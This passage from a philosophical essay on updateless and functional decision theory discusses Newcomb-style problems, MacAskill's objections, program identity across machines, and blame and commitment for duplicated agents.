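UDT can take this second case into account. Suppose an agent gives weight w to meeting the original problem and v to meeting the Revenge, and both predictors are perfect. A policy of taking one box in the original gains $999,000 there and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge, so it is better only if v is less than 99.9 per cent of w. A UDT agent that thought the Revenge more likely would take two boxes in the original. One of Schwarz's readers argued that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. If so, the weights favour one-boxing.

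Schwarz's first objection applies to UDT. He would say that once Omega asks for money in counterfactual mugging, the merits of the agent's policy are irrelevant.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) gives a harsher example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one holds a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying she had predicted the agent would take the right box. FDT recommends the left box. MacAskill thinks any agent that knows exactly what each act will lead to should choose the act with the better result.

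Demski replied that we should judge the choice by the probabilities that define the problem. Agents who go left almost never meet a bomb, and they save $100. The rare agent who does meet one is like a gambler who made a good bet, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. By this standard, going left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

Schwarz and MacAskill reject this standard. Another defender, dxu, argued that someone facing blackmail might be a hypothetical version of the real person, and that their decision whether to pay determines whether they are real or hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that no decision of his could make him hypothetical. As in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, he can be sure he is real only if the blackmailer doesn't predict by simulation. But if the blackmailer doesn't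 use simulation, dxu's argument needs the updateless standard, which Schwarz already rejects.

Schwarz would rather change what agents want. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, a twin who cares about her clone's prison sentence as much as her own should stay silent. If the clone is also silent, this reduces their combined sentence from ten years to two, and if the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever she does. This argument doesn't require her to control the clone, but it gives twins who remain selfish no reason to stay silent.

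### An ancestor as a near copy

One of Schwarz's cases involves a relative who follows the same decision theory but has different memories. A man is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that it would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have the child.

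A UDT1.1 son need not copy his father if their inputs differ, because his policy can assign a different action to each input. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 to the son if he lives without a child, 2 if he has one, and 0 if he never exists. The policy of having a child on the father's input but not on the son's is worth 10, while the policy of having a child on both is worth 2.

However, this calculation counts only the son's life. If the father wanted a good life for himself, he had a different utility function and no reason to follow a policy that sacrificed him. UDT could recommend a policy for both men only if someone specified how much weight the shared program gives to each man's life.

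### Which machines run the program?

All these accounts assume that we can tell when two physical systems run the same program. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether they do. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means there what it means to us, the foreign calculator gives the negative of each of our answers, but if people there use the sign the other way round, the two calculators do the same calculation. The physical facts are the same in both cases, so whether the calculations are the same depends on how we interpret those facts.

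A commenter replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a simple rule translates one's answers into the other's. Likewise, if an agent says "two-box" and its simulation says "deux boîtes", we can treat the answers as the same because that translation is the one that matters for the payoffs. The two may also differ in weight and power consumption, but those differences don't affect what is in the boxes.

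However, translations can be far-fetched. MacAskill suggested that some process in the US economy might match the agent's algorithm under some interpretation. If we then suppose that the agent's output is different, we have to suppose that the economy is different too. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must rule out such matches and that one is hard to find. He also thought we need such an account for other purposes. For example, if whether an organism is suffering depends on which computation it runs, there needs to be a fact about which computation it runs.

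Drescher found a related gap in UDT1. Dai's world program uses S for both the agent and the predictor's simulation, which builds in the assumption that they change together. Someone could instead describe the same situation with S for the agent and a fixed program S1 for the simulation, where S1 in fact gives the same answers as S. Supposing a different output from S would then not change the simulation's output, so the agent would take both boxes. Drescher thought Dai's version was right but wanted a principle to explain why.

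He noted that we have similar freedom to choose which facts to treat as inputs. Suppose one duplicate remembers growing up in Lisbon and another in Oslo. We could record their inputs as two different cities, or both as "the city where I grew up". Dai's formula directly links their outputs only under the second description. The commenter's reply suggests ignoring the city if it doesn't affect the payoffs. But a memory that doesn't affect the payoffs may still affect what the duplicate does, and then we would wrongly predict from the second description that the two will act alike.

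### When a tiny difference changes the verdict

MacAskill's other objection starts with a physical process that both makes people likely to take one box and puts money in that box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If the process is gradually made more complicated until it is a predictor reasoning about the agent, FDT's recommendation switches at some point to taking one box. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

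Demski and another commenter answered that every decision theory has such switches. If one hotel gradually raises its price, a traveller should at some point switch to the other. But the two hotels are almost equally good at that point, so little depends on the switch. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, if the theory counts a near copy as either the same program or a different one, the gap between the options doesn't shrink near the switch. Cooperating is better by $999,000 if the copy counts as the same program, and defecting is better by $1,000 if it doesn't.

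An agent can avoid this jump by treating its link to the copy as a matter of degree. The advantage of cooperating then falls smoothly as the copy becomes less reliable, and reaches zero when the copy is 50.05 per cent reliable, the same threshold as for the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Dai's mathematical intuition could supply the probabilities, but the agent would still need a reason to leave out correlations like the one between smoking and the lesion.

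Demski gives an example of a partial link. Suppose a predictor bases its prediction only on nationality, and a tenth of Scots as children read a fairy tale that influences how they choose. If one of these Scots chose differently, the others who read it might too. That change might be too small to alter the prediction, in which case the Scot should take both boxes.

Small changes in memory need not make duplicates' choices much less correlated. Carlsmith thinks an agent in a blue hat should still cooperate with a twin in a red one if their choices remain strongly correlated, and even with a twin whose makers have changed its values. He is less sure that an agent should cooperate after seeing a light that shows its twin has already chosen. The light may lead the agent to think it can't affect the twin's choice, while the twin, who saw no light, reasons as before. A false memory of having been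 persuaded by causal decision theory might also make the agent reason differently from its twin, though a false memory of a different breakfast probably wouldn't.

### Blame for acts on someone else's memories

Suppose a builder runs a shopkeeper's program on a second machine and gives this duplicate a false memory that its employer has withheld its wages for a year. The duplicate takes money from the till. The original's employer has always paid it, and the original has stolen nothing.

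If the original chose a whole policy, as a UDT1.1 agent does, that policy specified what to do given the duplicate's memory. A different policy might have prevented the theft, but this connection seems too weak for blame. The policy also covers countless memories that nobody will ever have. And since both machines follow the same policy, if the connection were enough, the duplicate would be equally to blame for everything the original does.

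We do learn from the policy that the original would take the money if it believed its employer owed it wages. We might think less of the original for that. But we would be judging its character, and our judgment would be the same if the builder had never made the duplicate.

Blame also usually depends on what someone knew, and the original may not know that the duplicate exists. If the builder had warned it, and it could have adopted a policy of checking such memories before acting on them but didn't, we could fairly call it careless. Even then, it would be to blame for the careless policy rather than for stealing. The duplicate also has an excuse, because it thought it was collecting a debt. Most of the blame belongs to the builder, who invented the memory and could foresee what the program would do with it.

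The case is less clear when both machines steal on identical inputs. If Soares is right that "you" refers to both copies, one agent has robbed two tills and is to blame for both thefts. On Drescher's account, the second theft is a consequence of the first machine's choice, but the second machine, a separate agent, also chose it. We don't normally blame people fully for what others freely do, even when they could have prevented it.

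### Parfit on taking a share

One could give each duplicate a share of the blame, just as divided responsibility gives it a share of the result. Derek Parfit criticised a similar idea, the "share of the total" view, in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The chapter belongs to a separate literature in moral philosophy and is about different people making their own choices.

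In one of Parfit's cases, you and three others can save a hundred lives, but only if all four of you take part in the rescue. If you leave, the hundred die, but you can save fifty others by yourself. On the share view, joining counts as saving 25 lives and leaving counts as saving 50, so you should leave. Parfit objects that fifty more people would then die. He argues that you should count the difference your act makes, which is a hundred lives if the other three join.

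Suppose the four rescuers are duplicates with identical inputs, and each could save a different fifty people alone. They save 100 people if they all join and 200 if they all leave. On the share view, each rescuer saves 25 people by joining and 50 by leaving, so each should leave, which is correct. If each rescuer were instead credited with all 100 lives for joining, each should join, and fewer people would be saved. Parfit's criticism of the share view depends on one person being able to leave while the others stay. That can't happen when the decisions are linked, and the share view then gives the right answer because dividing both totals by four doesn't change which is larger.

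Parfit also discusses two people who shoot someone at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter's choice alone changes whether the victim dies, but he argues that each can still act wrongly because together they kill. The updateless counterfactual gives a similar answer for two duplicates, since the victim would have lived if their program had returned "don't shoot". Neither argument implies that each shooter deserves half the blame, and committing a murder together does not make each person half as guilty as a lone murderer.

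### Keeping faith with a past self

In 2026 a LessWrong writer proposed an account of updateless choice that doesn't require control over the past. Both sides agree that an agent should sometimes bind itself in advance, for example to refuse blackmail. The agent could therefore make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent that has made this commitment pays the driver out of loyalty to its past self, and decision theorists can still call the payment irrational. The writer claims that this account gives the same recommendations as FDT, but doubts that it can ultimately avoid metaphysical questions.

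Drescher had already questioned this kind of reasoning. An agent that has cultivated a disposition still needs a reason to act on it when the time comes, unless cultivating it removed the later choice altogether. He saw no good explanation of why having cultivated the disposition would provide that reason. According to the proposal, loyalty to one's past self is itself a reason. That may persuade people who feel such loyalty, but it gives others no reason to pay.

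The answer also requires a past self who made the commitment. If a builder copies an agent that really made it, the duplicate remembers a promise that somebody made, and might regard it as binding. If the builder invents a whole life without the commitment, the duplicate has nobody to be loyal to. UDT would still apply to the duplicate, because UDT requires only a program and its starting weights. If the builder invents a memory of the commitment, the duplicate will probably keep the commitment, but its reason will be a false belief.

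Even if a duplicate makes the commitment as soon as it wakes, it may be too late. Its builder has had its program from the start, and may have acted on a prediction of what it would do before it made any promise. The proposal's author thinks people lose little by committing late, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough for the delay to matter, but a duplicate can't assume the same.
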